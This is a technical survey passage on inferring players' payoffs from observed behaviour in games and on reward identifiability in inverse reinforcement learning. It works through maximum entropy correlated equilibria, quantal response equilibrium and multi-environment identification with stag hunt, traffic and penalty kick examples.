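The dual problem can be much smaller than the game. Seven drivers with four routes each have 16,384 joint choices, but only 84 deviations that replace one route with another. With four features, the dual has 336 weights. Each step of solving it still requires a sum over all the joint choices, unless the game has a structure that simplifies the sum, such as each player's payoff depending only on a few neighbours.

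The worst-case argument from the single-agent case also applies to games. If actual play can be any distribution in the polytope, the maximum entropy prediction has the smallest worst-case log loss.

The observer also needs fairly few observations, because the method uses only averages of regret features and not the probability of every outcome. Let D be the number of deviations, K the number of features and Δ the largest possible regret in any one feature. In the first version of their paper, from 2011, Waugh and colleagues prove that

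(2/ε²) log(2DK/δ)

observations are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the largest regret in the sample exceeds the true one by at most εΔ times the sum of the absolute weights, for every weighting. For the seven drivers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 require about 1,900 observations. An eighth driver would quadruple the number of joint choices but add only about 27 observations to the bound.

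### Drivers, students and hotels

Waugh and colleagues simulated these seven drivers driving home at rush hour. The features were travel time, distance, fuel, and time spent stopped at junctions or in congestion. The drivers cared mainly about travel time and slightly about fuel, and they played an approximate correlated equilibrium that maximised their total payoff. The method came close to its best performance after 16 observations, far fewer than the bound requires. It predicted better than logistic regression on the outcomes' features, and better than a single-agent maximum entropy model of each driver. Simply counting outcomes gave better predictions only after about 10,000 observations.

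They also predicted play in four altered games, where counting past outcomes does not help. This requires the extra assumption that any weighting that gives the players low regret in the original game also gives them low regret in the altered one. The table shows the log loss in each altered game.

| Change to the game | Logistic regression | Inverse equilibrium method |
|---|---|---|
| A new highway | 4.18 | 3.09 |
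| An eighth driver | 4.06 | 3.48 |
| Fuel matters more to drivers | 3.50 | 3.14 |
| Roadworks on the main road | 3.35 | 2.97 |

Waugh and colleagues report a loss of about 6.8 for a uniform guess and about 2.7 for the true distribution. The units are unclear, since a uniform guess among 16,384 outcomes should have a loss of 14 bits, so the numbers are useful mainly for comparison. The simulation also favoured the method, because the drivers had payoffs linear in the recorded features and played close to a correlated equilibrium.

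In a harder test with human players, a laboratory game at Harvard had four students at a time decide whether to enter a market in which each entrant's payoff fell as more players entered. With expected payoff as the only feature, the inverse equilibrium method beat logistic regression at every sample size. When Waugh and colleagues added features that summarised earlier rounds, such as how often players had entered, both methods improved and the gap narrowed, with logistic regression doing best on small samples. These history features apparently captured much of what the regret features had contributed.

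The hotel study covered six real mid-scale chains in 40 Texas counties over 15 years, with 2,205 quarterly observations. In each quarter a chain could open a hotel, close one or do nothing, which makes 729 joint outcomes. In over 80% of the observations, no chain opened or closed a hotel. Waugh and colleagues used features of each county, such as population, income and building regulations, and required the prediction to match average payoff features as well as regret features. Compared with a model that used only smoothed outcome frequencies, logistic regression reduced the log loss by 2.6%, a single-agent maximum entropy model by 4.3% and the inverse equilibrium method by 6.3%.

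All three did about equally well at predicting whether any chain would act. The advantage came from predicting which chain would act, where we would expect competition between chains to matter. But the overall gain was only about a tenth of a bit per quarter. The test also held out random observations from the same data, so it does not show how well the method would predict the effect of a new regulation.

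### When the payoffs are known

The maximum entropy rule can also select an equilibrium when the observer already knows the payoffs. *Maximum Entropy Correlated Equilibria* (Ortiz, Schapire and Kakade, 2007) proposes choosing the correlated equilibrium with the greatest entropy. There is exactly one, because the correlated equilibria of a game form a polytope and entropy has a single peak on it. Its probabilities have the same exponential form as before, but with known regrets and one nonnegative number for each deviation. A deviation's number is positive only if the player is indifferent between obeying and deviating.

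In the stag hunt, the distribution with the greatest entropy puts probability 1/4 on each outcome. Under this distribution, a hunter told to play Hare expects the partner to play either action with equal chance, and so does better to disobey and play Stag. Obeying is worthwhile only if, when the hunter is told to play Hare, the partner plays Hare with probability at least 3/4. For both hunters to obey, the outcome where both play Hare must therefore be at least three times as likely as each outcome where they choose different actions.

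A recommendation to play Stag needs no such help, because a hunter will follow it even if the partner plays Stag only a quarter of the time. So if each mismatch has probability m, both playing Hare gets 3m and both playing Stag gets the remaining 1 − 5m. The entropy is greatest at

m = 1/(5 + 3^0.6) ≈ 0.144.

The rule therefore assigns probability 0.43 to both playing Hare, 0.28 to both playing Stag and 0.14 to each mismatch. Both hunters get more when both play Stag, and Stag is also the safer choice by risk dominance. Hare still gets more weight because a hunter told to play Hare will obey only if the other hunter is much more likely to play Hare than Stag. If a stag were worth 10 instead of 3, the probability of both playing Hare would rise to 0.53, and that of both playing Stag would be 0.36. Both playing Hare remains more likely than both playing Stag however much the stag is worth.

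This distribution is hard to believe as a forecast for two hunters who know these payoffs. It would arise if they played the mixed Nash equilibrium 77% of the time and both played Stag otherwise, and their average payoff would be only 1.27 each. It does guarantee the observer a log loss of at most 1.28, whichever correlated equilibrium the hunters are in. But a uniform guess always has a log loss of 1.39, so knowing the payoffs and assuming equilibrium improves the guarantee only slightly.

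The inverse equilibrium method can also give this prediction. Suppose the observer records only how much meat each hunter gets, 3 for a stag and 1 for a hare, and assumes that hunters want more of it. In the region where half the pairs play Stag and half play Hare, the largest observed regret is zero, from the trivial deviation. The prediction then only has to ensure that no deviation has positive regret, which is true of every correlated equilibrium. The observer predicts mismatches 29% of the time without having seen one. With separate features for stags and hares, the method reproduced the data exactly.

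Waugh and colleagues acknowledge that their condition treats players as having no preference among equilibria. They address this by also requiring the prediction to match the observed average payoff features. The hunters get 2 units of meat each on average, and with this requirement the prediction becomes 58% for both playing Stag, 25% for both playing Hare and 8% for each mismatch. The prediction is still wrong about the mismatches, but it no longer favours Hare.

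### Is this the equilibrium that players reach?

Ortiz and colleagues hoped that maximum entropy might describe where players end up, as it does for many physical systems. When players in a repeated game each follow a simple rule that reduces their own regret, the frequencies of joint outcomes approach the set of correlated equilibria, so a shared history can coordinate play without an outside signal such as a traffic light. But in preliminary experiments by Ortiz and colleagues, play under such rules did not seem to settle on any particular equilibrium, including the one with the most entropy. They also designed a negotiation procedure in which players repeatedly adjust proposals for a joint distribution until they reach the maximum entropy equilibrium, but real players would have to adopt that procedure.

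The stronger case for the rule is that it avoids disastrous predictions. *Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2011) illustrates this with Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. With the paper's payoffs, the maximum entropy equilibrium gives all four outcomes probability 1/4, including a crash. The other three equilibria it lists give a crash probability zero, so an observer who predicted with one of them would suffer an infinite loss the first time the drivers crashed.

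Researchers extended the rule to Markov games by using causal entropy and tested it on 100 random games with four players. They computed the equilibria selected by seven rules, such as the greatest total payoff or the lowest payoff for a chosen player, and used each equilibrium to predict the others. The maximum entropy equilibrium had an average log loss of 3.5 bits. The other six averaged between 4.2 and 5.9 bits, even after excluding outcomes to which they had assigned zero probability. A uniform guess among the 16 joint actions would have lost 4 bits. This confirms that the rule is robust when the observer does not know which equilibrium the players are in. It is not evidence about real players, since every player in the test followed an equilibrium that the researchers had computed.

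The rule also does not identify payoffs. Chicken has the same maximum entropy equilibrium as a game whose payoffs are the same in every outcome, so an observer who sees all four outcomes equally often cannot tell which game is being played. When payoffs are unknown, the inverse equilibrium method returns a separate weight vector for each deviation, or 84 vectors for the seven drivers. Waugh and colleagues suggest a way to average these into one estimate of the players' weights, but their guarantees cover regret and prediction, not the accuracy of this estimate.

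### Recent inverse methods

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* also applies maximum entropy to games, in this case with populations so large that each agent responds only to the overall distribution of states, such as the share of computers infected with malware. The method fixes this distribution at its observed value and searches for the highest-entropy policy that would reproduce it. This makes the game close to a single-agent problem, and in simulations the recovered policies closely matched the original ones. The method works for behaviour in the observed equilibrium, but after a change of policy the distribution would probably shift, and the observer would again have to work out which equilibrium the population will reach.

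Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games*, estimate the payoffs and the players' position in the correlated equilibrium polytope together. In a version of Chicken, with play drawn from the maximum entropy equilibrium, the average error in the payoff weights after 2,000 observations was 0.084, compared with 0.126 for an earlier linear programming method. But the joint frequencies in a game with four outcomes contain only three independent numbers. The method has to estimate four for the position alone, besides the payoffs, so other payoffs must fit the same frequencies equally well.

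In traffic simulations by Aguirre Salazar and colleagues, the method predicted the actions of two drivers at a crossing with 86% accuracy when a signal correlated their actions by telling them whether to wait or go. When the drivers acted without a signal, the method no longer fitted their behaviour well. The researchers then used a model in which each driver responds noisily to the other's last action. This model was right 73% of the time.

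Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, use the rule mainly because, when players are allowed a small gain from deviating, it gives every game a single equilibrium that changes smoothly with the payoffs. They train a neural network to take a desired distribution of play and produce a game whose maximum entropy equilibrium is close to it. One network handles two-player games with 2 to 16 actions per player. On random targets, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (zero for a perfect match) was 0.175 when an exact solver computed the equilibria, compared with 0.400 for a uniform distribution. The divergence was 0.056 under the fast approximation used in training, so the network had probably learnt to exploit some of the approximation's errors.

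Because many games can share an equilibrium, Thoma and colleagues feed the network random noise along with the target, so that it can output one game instead of an average of several. This works for someone designing a market or a contract, who can use any game that leads to the desired play, provided the players reach the maximum entropy equilibrium. But an observer who wants to know the players' actual payoffs could get a different answer from a different draw of the noise.

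## Noisy players and quantal response equilibrium

A single agent's mistakes reveal how much worse its other actions are, so an observer might hope that noisy play would also narrow down the payoffs in a game. The usual model of such play is the logit quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. Each player takes action a with probability

π(a) = exp(U(a)/λ) / Σ exp(U(b)/λ),

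where U(a) is the average payoff of a against the other players' strategies. The others follow the same formula, so everyone responds to how the others really play, mistakes included. (McKelvey and Palfrey's own λ is the inverse of the one here, so theirs rises as players become more precise.) The same equilibrium arises if nobody makes mistakes but each player has a private Gumbel taste shock for every action, as in Rust's model of a single agent.

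Taking logarithms and comparing two actions gives

λ log(π(a)/π(b)) = U(a) − U(b).

An observer who knows λ and the frequencies of play knows the left side of the equation. The frequencies are also the weights in the averages U, so the equation is linear in the unknown payoffs. A Nash equilibrium gives equations only for the actions a player uses, and inequalities for the rest. Noisy players use every action, so every comparison between two actions gives an equation.

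In the stag hunt, let g_S be what a hunter gains by matching a partner who plays Stag, and g_H the gain from matching one who plays Hare. The true values are 3 and 1. With λ = 1, each hunter plays Stag 94% of the time, and the observer learns that

0.94 g_S − 0.06 g_H = 2.76.

Constant payoffs no longer fit, because they would make a hunter play Stag half the time. The standoff doesn't fit either, since its gains of 0 and −9 give only about 0.5 on the left side.

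### Does noise leave only one equilibrium?

Researchers often adopt this model because they expect noise to leave only one equilibrium, which would remove the problem of equilibrium selection. The stag hunt shows that this depends on how much noise there is. If the partner plays Stag with probability p, Stag is better than Hare by 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1. A hunter's probability of playing Stag rises with the partner's, so neither can play it more often than the other in equilibrium, and both have the same p. It must satisfy

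p = 1/(1 + exp(−(4p − 1)/λ)).

| Noise level λ | Probability of Stag in each equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.94 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.03, 0.13, 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.00, 0.22, 1.00 |

The number of solutions changes at λ ≈ 0.279. Below that level, a hunter who expects the partner to play Hare plays Hare often enough to justify the partner in expecting the same. As λ falls to 0, the three solutions approach the three Nash equilibria, so a little noise does not resolve the selection problem.

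McKelvey and Palfrey proved that any game has a single equilibrium when there is enough noise. They also showed that in almost every game, following this equilibrium as the noise gradually falls to zero leads to one particular Nash equilibrium, which gives another selection rule. This rule selects Stag in the stag hunt and Hare in the version where a hare hunter always gets 2. But hunters need not have started noisy. Two hunters with λ = 0.25 who have settled near Hare may well stay there. If λ rose to 0.3 for a while, the equilibrium near Hare would vanish, and learning could take them to Stag, where they would remain after the noise fell again.

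The amount of noise needed to leave only one equilibrium depends on the size of the payoffs. In the earlier example where the hunters choose once and receive the result at every later step, γ = 0.9 multiplies the stakes by 9, so the noise level λ must exceed about 2.5. With γ = 0.99, it must exceed about 28. A noise level of 1, which was more than enough in the one-shot game, leaves three equilibria for both values of γ.

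In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, any positive amount of noise is enough. Let Q be the table of payoffs to player 1, and suppose that the strategies x and y form one equilibrium and x′ and y′ another. The logit formula then gives

λ Σ (x − x′)(log x − log x′) = (x − x′)·Q(y − y′)

λ Σ (y − y′)(log y − log y′) = −(x − x′)·Q(y − y′).

The right sides sum to zero. Each left side is positive unless the two strategies are the same, because the logarithm is an increasing function, so the two equilibria must be the same. The argument fails in the stag hunt because the hunters' payoffs are equal instead of opposite, so both right sides can be positive.

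Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, prove uniqueness for a broader class of competitive games. In these games, each player plays two-player games against several neighbours, using the same strategy in all of them, and the players' suitably weighted payoffs sum to zero. Such a game can have infinitely many Nash equilibria with different payoffs, but it has exactly one quantal response equilibrium if every player is noisy. A standard model of learning converges to it exponentially fast from any starting point at which every action has positive probability. If some players have no noise, play can cycle forever. For games in general, Leonardos and colleagues prove only that an equilibrium exists.

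Freihaut and Ramponi cite this work for the claim that entropy regularisation, which adds λ times entropy to each player's objective, leaves a single equilibrium. They apply the claim to general-sum Markov games, in which payoffs need not sum to zero, and their main text sets no minimum for λ. The stag hunt is such a game, so the claim is false without a further condition. Their description of the feasible rewards doesn't depend on the claim, because the logit equations hold in whichever equilibrium the players are in. But multiple equilibria matter when an inferred reward is used, because players trained on it with little noise may settle in an equilibrium that nobody observed, as they could without noise.

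### More payoffs than equations

A two-player game has 2mn unknown payoffs when one player has m actions and the other has n, but the logit formula gives only m + n − 2 equations. The observer can use the noise to infer how the averages U(a) differ, but the averaging ambiguity described earlier remains.

For the hunters with λ = 1, one equation links the two gains. The true gains of 3 and 1 satisfy it, but so do gains of about 2.87 and −1. With the second pair, Stag is better whatever the partner does, as in the Stag-only game. Both pairs predict the same play at λ = 1 but not at λ = 0.25, where the true game has three equilibria and the other game has one.

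The noisy observations rule out some of the worst mistakes. For a mismatch to become a Nash equilibrium, g_S would have to be zero or less, and g_H would then have to be below −46. Freihaut and Ramponi similarly found, after repeatedly inferring rewards from simulated play of a stag hunt, that rewards inferred from noisy play created no new pure-strategy equilibria, whereas rewards inferred from a Nash equilibrium often did.

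An early version of their paper contains an example in which the observer recovers both gains. The hunters have identical payoffs but different noise levels, which amount to 2 and 1 in the notation used here. The noisier hunter plays Stag 78% of the time and the other 89%. Each faces a partner with different habits, so the observer gets two different equations:

0.89 g_S − 0.11 g_H = 2.58

0.78 g_S − 0.22 g_H = 2.14.

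The solution is roughly 3 and 1. With equal noise levels, both hunters would have played Stag equally often and the two equations would have been identical. Freihaut and Ramponi present the example as evidence that noise excludes the misleading payoffs, but the example depends on the observer knowing both noise levels and that the payoffs are identical.

The calculation is also sensitive to sampling error. If the observer measures the noisier hunter's frequency as 80% instead of 78.4%, a typical error after about 650 rounds, the inferred gains become 3.5 and 3.3. The hunters then appear to value matching on Hare almost as much as matching on Stag. The data contain little information about g_H because both partners rarely play Hare.

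The same difficulty appears in Markov games. Given one player's average reward for an action, an observer can freely choose the rewards against all but one of the opponent's actions and solve for the last one. This requires dividing by the probability of that last action, which magnifies any error if the action is rare. Freihaut and Ramponi prove a bound on the number of samples needed to estimate the feasible set. The bound has the smallest action probability to the fourth power in its denominator, so halving that probability multiplies the bound by sixteen.

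### Zero-sum games with known features

In a zero-sum game, a single payoff table describes both players' interests, so both players' behaviour provides information about it. This still leaves mn unknown payoffs for m + n − 2 equations. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, therefore also assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of d known features, so only the d weights are unknown.

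Suppose a penalty taker and a goalkeeper each choose left or right. The penalty taker's payoff is θ₁ if the two choose different sides, plus θ₂ for kicking to the left, which is the stronger side. The goalkeeper's payoff is the negative of this. If the penalty taker kicks left with probability x and the goalkeeper dives left with probability y, the two logit equations are

(1 − 2y)θ₁ + θ₂ = λ log(x/(1 − x))

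(2x − 1)θ₁ = λ log(y/(1 − y)).

With λ = 1, θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 1, the penalty taker kicks left 62.5% of the time and the goalkeeper dives left 62.2% of the time. An observer who knows these frequencies can get θ₁ = 2 from the second equation and then θ₂ = 1 from the first.

In general, each equation has d coefficients, one for each weight. Liao and colleagues prove that the weights are unique exactly when d of the equations are linearly independent, which they call the rank condition. It requires d to be at most m + n − 2, but this is not sufficient, because the coefficients also depend on how the players behave. If the penalty taker had no stronger side, both players would choose left half the time. The first equation would give θ₂ = 0, but θ₁ would drop out of both equations. The players would then behave the same way whether an open goal was worth 2 or 200.

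To estimate the weights, Liao and colleagues count how often each player takes each action, put these frequencies into the equations and solve by least squares. The squared error in the payoff table shrinks in proportion to (m² + n²)/N for N observations, apart from a term for the confidence level. If the rank condition fails, they return the set of all weight vectors, up to a chosen size, that satisfy the equations within a tolerance. With a suitable tolerance, this set contains all the feasible weights with high probability and converges to them as the data grow. Anyone who needs a single answer can take the smallest feasible weight vector, but this adds an assumption that the weights are small, much like the penalties on large rewards in the single-agent methods.

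In a longer version from 2026, Liao and colleagues report simulations with between a thousand and a million observations, each repeated 100 times. In a game with two features, where one player had four actions and the other had six, the errors in the weights and payoffs fell roughly as 1/√N. In a game with six features and six actions per player, the rank condition failed even though there were ten equations. The inferred weights did not approach the true ones, but the equilibrium computed from them approached the true equilibrium, so checking only the predicted behaviour would not have revealed the error.

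Liao and colleagues extend their method to zero-sum Markov games that end after a fixed number of steps. They estimate the action values at each step from the logit equations, then subtract the expected value of the next state to get the rewards. The reward at a given step is unique only if the rank condition holds at that step and at every later one. In a simulation with four states, five actions per player and six steps, the average error in the players' probabilities fell from 0.0071 with 10,000 samples to 0.0024 with 100,000, close to the expected rate. The reward error fell only from 2.46 to 1.44, and doubling the sample from 50,000 to 100,000 reduced it by 8%. These figures fit better with a reward error that is levelling off above zero, although Liao and colleagues take the results as confirmation that the reward estimates are consistent.

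The simulations drew all these data from the assumed equilibrium, with a known noise level and the correct features. They therefore test the estimation, but not whether the model fits real opponents.

### Payoffs that separate by player

We can also reduce the unknowns by assuming separable payoffs, f(a) + h(b), where a is the player's own action and b the opponent's. The opponent's behaviour then adds the same amount to U(a) for every a, so the player's log odds determine f up to a constant, as they would for a single agent choosing once. They contain no information about h.

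In a zero-sum game the opponent's payoff is −f(a) − h(b), so the observer can recover h from the opponent's log odds in the same way. The observer then knows the whole payoff table up to one added constant. There are (m − 1) + (n − 1) unknown differences and the same number of equations. Freihaut and Ramponi make a related argument for zero-sum Markov games in the early version of their paper.

Separability is a strong assumption in a one-shot game, and it doesn't suit a goalkeeper. It is more plausible when two firms serve separate groups of customers and affect each other only through something like a common tax, though one could then study each firm as a single agent.

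### When the noise level is unknown

Every calculation so far has required the observer to know λ. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, try to estimate it together with the payoffs in the zero-sum setting of Liao and colleagues. They face the same scale problem that arises with a single agent, because behaviour depends only on the ratio of the payoffs to λ.

They resolve this by assuming that the weight vector θ has a known length, which they set to 1. They prove that θ and λ are then unique exactly when the rank condition holds and the players don't choose all their actions equally often. To estimate them, they first use least squares to find the ratio θ/λ, then use the assumed length of θ to find λ.

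For the penalty taker and the goalkeeper, the ratio is (2, 1), which has length √5, about 2.24. Setting the length of θ to 1 gives λ = 0.45, θ₁ = 0.89 and θ₂ = 0.45, although the true noise level was 1. The observer has correctly learnt that an open goal matters twice as much as the stronger side. But the estimate of λ is only as accurate as the assumed length, and no amount of data would correct it.

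Virk and colleagues acknowledge this and test it in a game with 20 actions per player and eight features. They varied the assumed length from a tenth of the true length to ten times the true length. The relative sizes of the weights stayed accurate, but the estimated noise level was off by the same factor as the assumed length. They say the relative sizes are often enough to model behaviour, which is reasonable if the players' noise won't change. To measure λ, the observer needs payoffs in known units. Laboratory experiments come closest to this because the experimenter sets the amounts of money. McKelvey and Palfrey fitted their model to such experiments.

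### Can the model fit any behaviour?

The equations above also depend on the logit formula, which follows from Gumbel shocks. Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok showed in 2008 that if the distribution of the shocks is unrestricted, quantal response equilibrium can fit any frequencies of play in any single game, whatever the payoffs. Its good fit to experimental data, which economists often cite in its defense, may therefore be very weak evidence for it.

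For example, suppose each hunter in the stag hunt plays Stag 30% of the time. Stag then earns 0.9 on average and Hare 0.7, so the hunters mostly choose the worse action. The logit formula can't produce this at any noise level. But suppose a private shock with mean zero raises the appeal of Hare relative to Stag by 0.3 with probability 0.7, and lowers it by 0.7 with probability 0.3. Hare is the better choice whenever the shock favors it, which is 70% of the time, so the observed frequencies are an equilibrium.

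An observer who doesn't know the payoffs therefore can't rule out any payoff table. So the earlier equations depend heavily on the logit assumption, and evidence for that assumption has to come from something other than its fit to one game.

Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Palfrey responded in 2005 to an early draft of the argument. They proposed restricting the model to what they called regular quantal response equilibria, in which players choose better actions more often than worse ones and choose an action more often when its payoff rises. Regularity excludes the shocks in the example, and it can be tested when the payoffs are known. If both hunters in the stag hunt play Stag with probability p, regularity requires p to be below 1/4 or above 1/2, because in between they would usually choose the worse action.

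An observer who doesn't know the payoffs can infer much less from regularity than from the logit formula. If the hunters play Stag 94% of the time, the logit formula implies that 0.94 g_S − 0.06 g_H equals 2.76, while regularity implies only that it is positive.

Haile and colleagues also discussed testing the model across several games, assuming that the distribution of shocks stays the same. A player with two actions must then choose an action at least as often when its advantage is larger. For example, a hunter who plays Stag 30% of the time when its advantage is 0.2 can't play it only 20% of the time when its advantage is 1. Data can therefore refute the model, provided the shocks are the same across games, which is easier to believe for similar tasks in one laboratory session than for markets in different years.

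### Adversarial learning with several agents

Before this work on feasible sets, Lantao Yu, Jiaming Song and Stefano Ermon took a more practical approach to noisy players. In 2019 they extended adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to several agents, with a separate classifier and inferred reward for each.

They used the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium instead of quantal response equilibrium, which is hard to work with because each player's probabilities depend on everyone else's. They supposed that the agents keep revising their planned actions before they act. Each revision is a noisy response to the others' current planned actions, not to their average behaviour. The equilibrium is the long-run distribution of the planned actions. Each agent's probabilities, given the others' actions, then follow a simple softmax formula, so the method can learn them without computing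 an equilibrium.

The two concepts can make quite different predictions. If the hunters have λ = 1 and revise one at a time, in the long run both play Stag 81% of the time and both play Hare 11% of the time. Under quantal response equilibrium, both play Hare only 0.4% of the time, because the hunters choose independently. The revision process also has exactly one long-run distribution at any positive noise level, since it can eventually reach every combination of actions, though this may take very long. With λ = 0.1, a hunter whose partner plans Hare will try Stag only about once in 22,000 revisions. The revision process suits agents who can observe and adjust to each other better than it suits players who choose once without communicating.

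Yu and colleagues tested their method in small simulated worlds where agents cooperate to reach landmarks or compete for them. They measured how well the method recovered rewards by the correlation between the inferred and true values, and reported higher correlations than for an adversarial imitation method. Freihaut and Ramponi later used the same kind of measure and found higher correlations when they inferred rewards from noisy play than from a Nash equilibrium.

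Correlation usefully ignores an added constant and the scale of the reward, but it can mislead about incentives. If an observer of the stag hunt wrongly adds the earlier bonus of 5 whenever the partner plays Hare, the inferred payoffs still give the hunter exactly the right incentives, but their correlation with the true payoffs over the four outcomes is only 0.09. The Stag-only game has a correlation of 0.75, although it lacks two of the true game's three equilibria. A high average correlation therefore doesn't show that the inferred rewards would lead to the right behaviour in a changed game.

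Later work moved away from this equilibrium concept. Freihaut and Ramponi recount that in 2021 Justin Fu and colleagues returned to treating each agent as a single agent facing fixed opponents, and pointed out the limits of observing just one Nash equilibrium. In 2022 Jibang Wu and colleagues studied games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. They found that a noisy follower reveals more about its payoffs than an exact one, and that the leader can learn those payoffs without the number of observations growing exponentially with the number of actions. Unlike the observers in this section, the leader can change its own strategy and watch how the follower's response changes.

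## Observing the same agents under changed conditions

A leader who changes strategy gets evidence that longer observation under one strategy could not provide. The same is true of changing the conditions a single agent faces. Each set of conditions has its own feasible set of rewards, and if the agent's reward stays the same throughout, it lies in all of these sets. A change of conditions therefore helps if it rules out rewards that fitted the earlier behaviour.

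### Two transition laws or two discount factors

Behaviour in one environment leaves a noisily optimal agent's reward open up to shaping, with one free value v(s) for each state. Suppose the observer sees the agent under two sets of conditions, which may differ in the transition law, the discount factor or both. The formula for the reward must then give the same answer twice:

λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′|s,a) v₁(s′) = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′|s,a) v₂(s′).

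With n states and k actions, there are nk equations in 2n unknown values. Cao and colleagues prove that if the conditions differ enough, the equations either determine the reward up to an added constant or have no solution, in which case no single reward explains both policies.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Paul Rolland and colleagues, gives a simple test for whether two policies identify the reward up to a constant. The observer puts the coefficients of the unknown values into a matrix and computes its rank, the number of linearly independent columns. The policies identify the reward exactly when the rank is 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. The rank can't be 2n, because adding a constant to every reward changes no decision.

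In the two-state world with γ = 0.9, let the second set of conditions be the one with swapped controls in L. The matrix below has the signs in its last two columns reversed, which doesn't affect the rank.

| State and action | v₁(L) | v₁(R) | v₂(L) | v₂(R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, stay | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | −0.9 |
| L, move | 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| R, stay | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| R, move | −0.9 | 1 | −0.9 | 1 |

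To find the rank, we look for weights on the columns that make every row add up to zero. The third row requires opposite weights on v₁(R) and v₂(R), the fourth requires opposite weights on v₁(L) and v₂(L), and the first requires equal weights on v₂(L) and v₂(R). One weight therefore determines the other three, so the rank is 4 − 1 = 3, which is 2n − 1.

Suppose λ = 1 and the agent took its preferred action 80% of the time under the old controls. After the swap, it goes from L to R 80% of the time and stays in R 80% of the time. Solving the equations gives both actions in R a reward 1.54 higher than both actions in L. An observer who saw only the old controls had to assume that the reward depends only on the state to reach this answer, but an observer who has seen both sets of controls can infer this from the behaviour. If the agent had kept pressing its old buttons 80% of the time, the observer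 would have inferred that it cares about the buttons and is indifferent between L and R.

Changing only the discount factor can also be enough to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues show that, with the transition law fixed, observing an agent's policies at two discount factors identifies the reward if and only if a single policy would identify a state-only reward. In the two-state world, if γ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, an agent that cares about the place goes to R only 68% of the time, while an agent that cares about the buttons still presses its favourite 80% of the time. The worker with morning and evening tasks does not meet the condition, so no pair of discount factors identifies that worker's reward.

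The observer has to know both discount factors, which is hard when studying people in daily life. An experimenter can create a known change by varying the chance that the task ends after each step. A 10% chance of ending has the same effect as multiplying the discount factor by 0.9.

Some rewards stay hidden in every environment. If a farmer enjoys sunny days but can't affect the weather, nothing the farmer does will reveal this. Rolland and colleagues prove that observing more environments can't identify the reward when part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. But for the same reason, the hidden part may not matter for prediction. They show that every reward that fits two environments gives the right policy in a third if and only if watching an agent there would reveal nothing more about the reward.

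One test used a grid where a random wind pushes the agent around. Observing agents under four different winds was enough to predict behaviour under a new wind, although the reward remained unidentified. In a model of a firm's investment with 400 states, the rank was only 552, and identification required 799, but the inferred reward still gave the right policy in a much more volatile economy. Assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, such as sales and investment, identified it completely.

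### How different the conditions need to be

The rank condition either holds or fails, and a tiny change of conditions can be enough to make it hold. Suppose the controls are not swapped, but "move" starts to fail one time in a hundred. The rank is again 3. An agent that cares about being in R now takes its preferred action 79.98% of the time instead of 80%, while an agent that cares only about the buttons stays at 80%. Even an observer who knew the original policy exactly would need roughly 13 million steps to tell the two agents apart. After the swap, the first agent goes from L to R 80% of the time and the second 20%, so about a dozen visits to L would probably be enough.

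Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which such weak evidence could lead to inferring the negative of the true reward. An agent receives a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the other. In the first environment, its actions have no effect on where it goes, and in the second, one action has a slight effect. The rank condition holds, but the agent behaves almost randomly in both environments, so the negative fits nearly as well as the true reward. In a third environment, the agent can choose to stay in the good state. It would stay 66% of the time under the true reward and 36% under the negative.

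They replace the rank condition with principal angles. Each environment's shaping terms form a subspace, the equivalent of a line or plane through the origin in more dimensions. All these subspaces contain the constant rewards. If two of them share any other direction, the angle there is zero and the rank condition fails. If the angle is small but positive, a small error in the estimated policies can cause a large error in the reward.

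In the two-state world, each subspace has one direction besides the constants. Setting h(L) = 1 and h(R) = −1 gives that direction. In the order of the table's rows, h(s) − 0.9h(next state) is then (0.1, 1.9, −0.1, −1.9) under the old controls and (1.9, 0.1, −0.1, −1.9) after the swap. The angle between these is 56°. If, instead of swapping the controls, we make "move" fail one time in a hundred, the angle is 0.03°. Swapping the controls in both states would give 84°, close to the maximum of 90°.

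Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward learnt in two sufficiently different environments transfers to any transition law, meaning that the resulting policy is nearly optimal under the true reward. They also give conditions under which a reward learnt in one environment transfers to small changes in the transition law. Both results hold for rewards that fit the demonstrators' behaviour only approximately, so they apply to finite data.

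### Letting the observer choose

An observer who can design the environments needs surprisingly few of them. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study an agent that always acts optimally and whose reward depends only on the state. No environment can reveal the additive constant or the scale of such a reward, so they aim to find the rest of it.

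If the observer can impose any transition law, their method has two stages. The first finds the best and worst states. The observer pairs up the states and lets the agent choose which state in each pair to stay in for ever. One environment can contain all the pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates. In the second stage, the agent in each remaining state chooses between staying there for ever and taking a gamble that leads permanently to either the best or the worst state. The observer tests all the states at once and adjusts the odds of each gamble until the agent is close to indifferent, halving the uncertainty with each adjustment.

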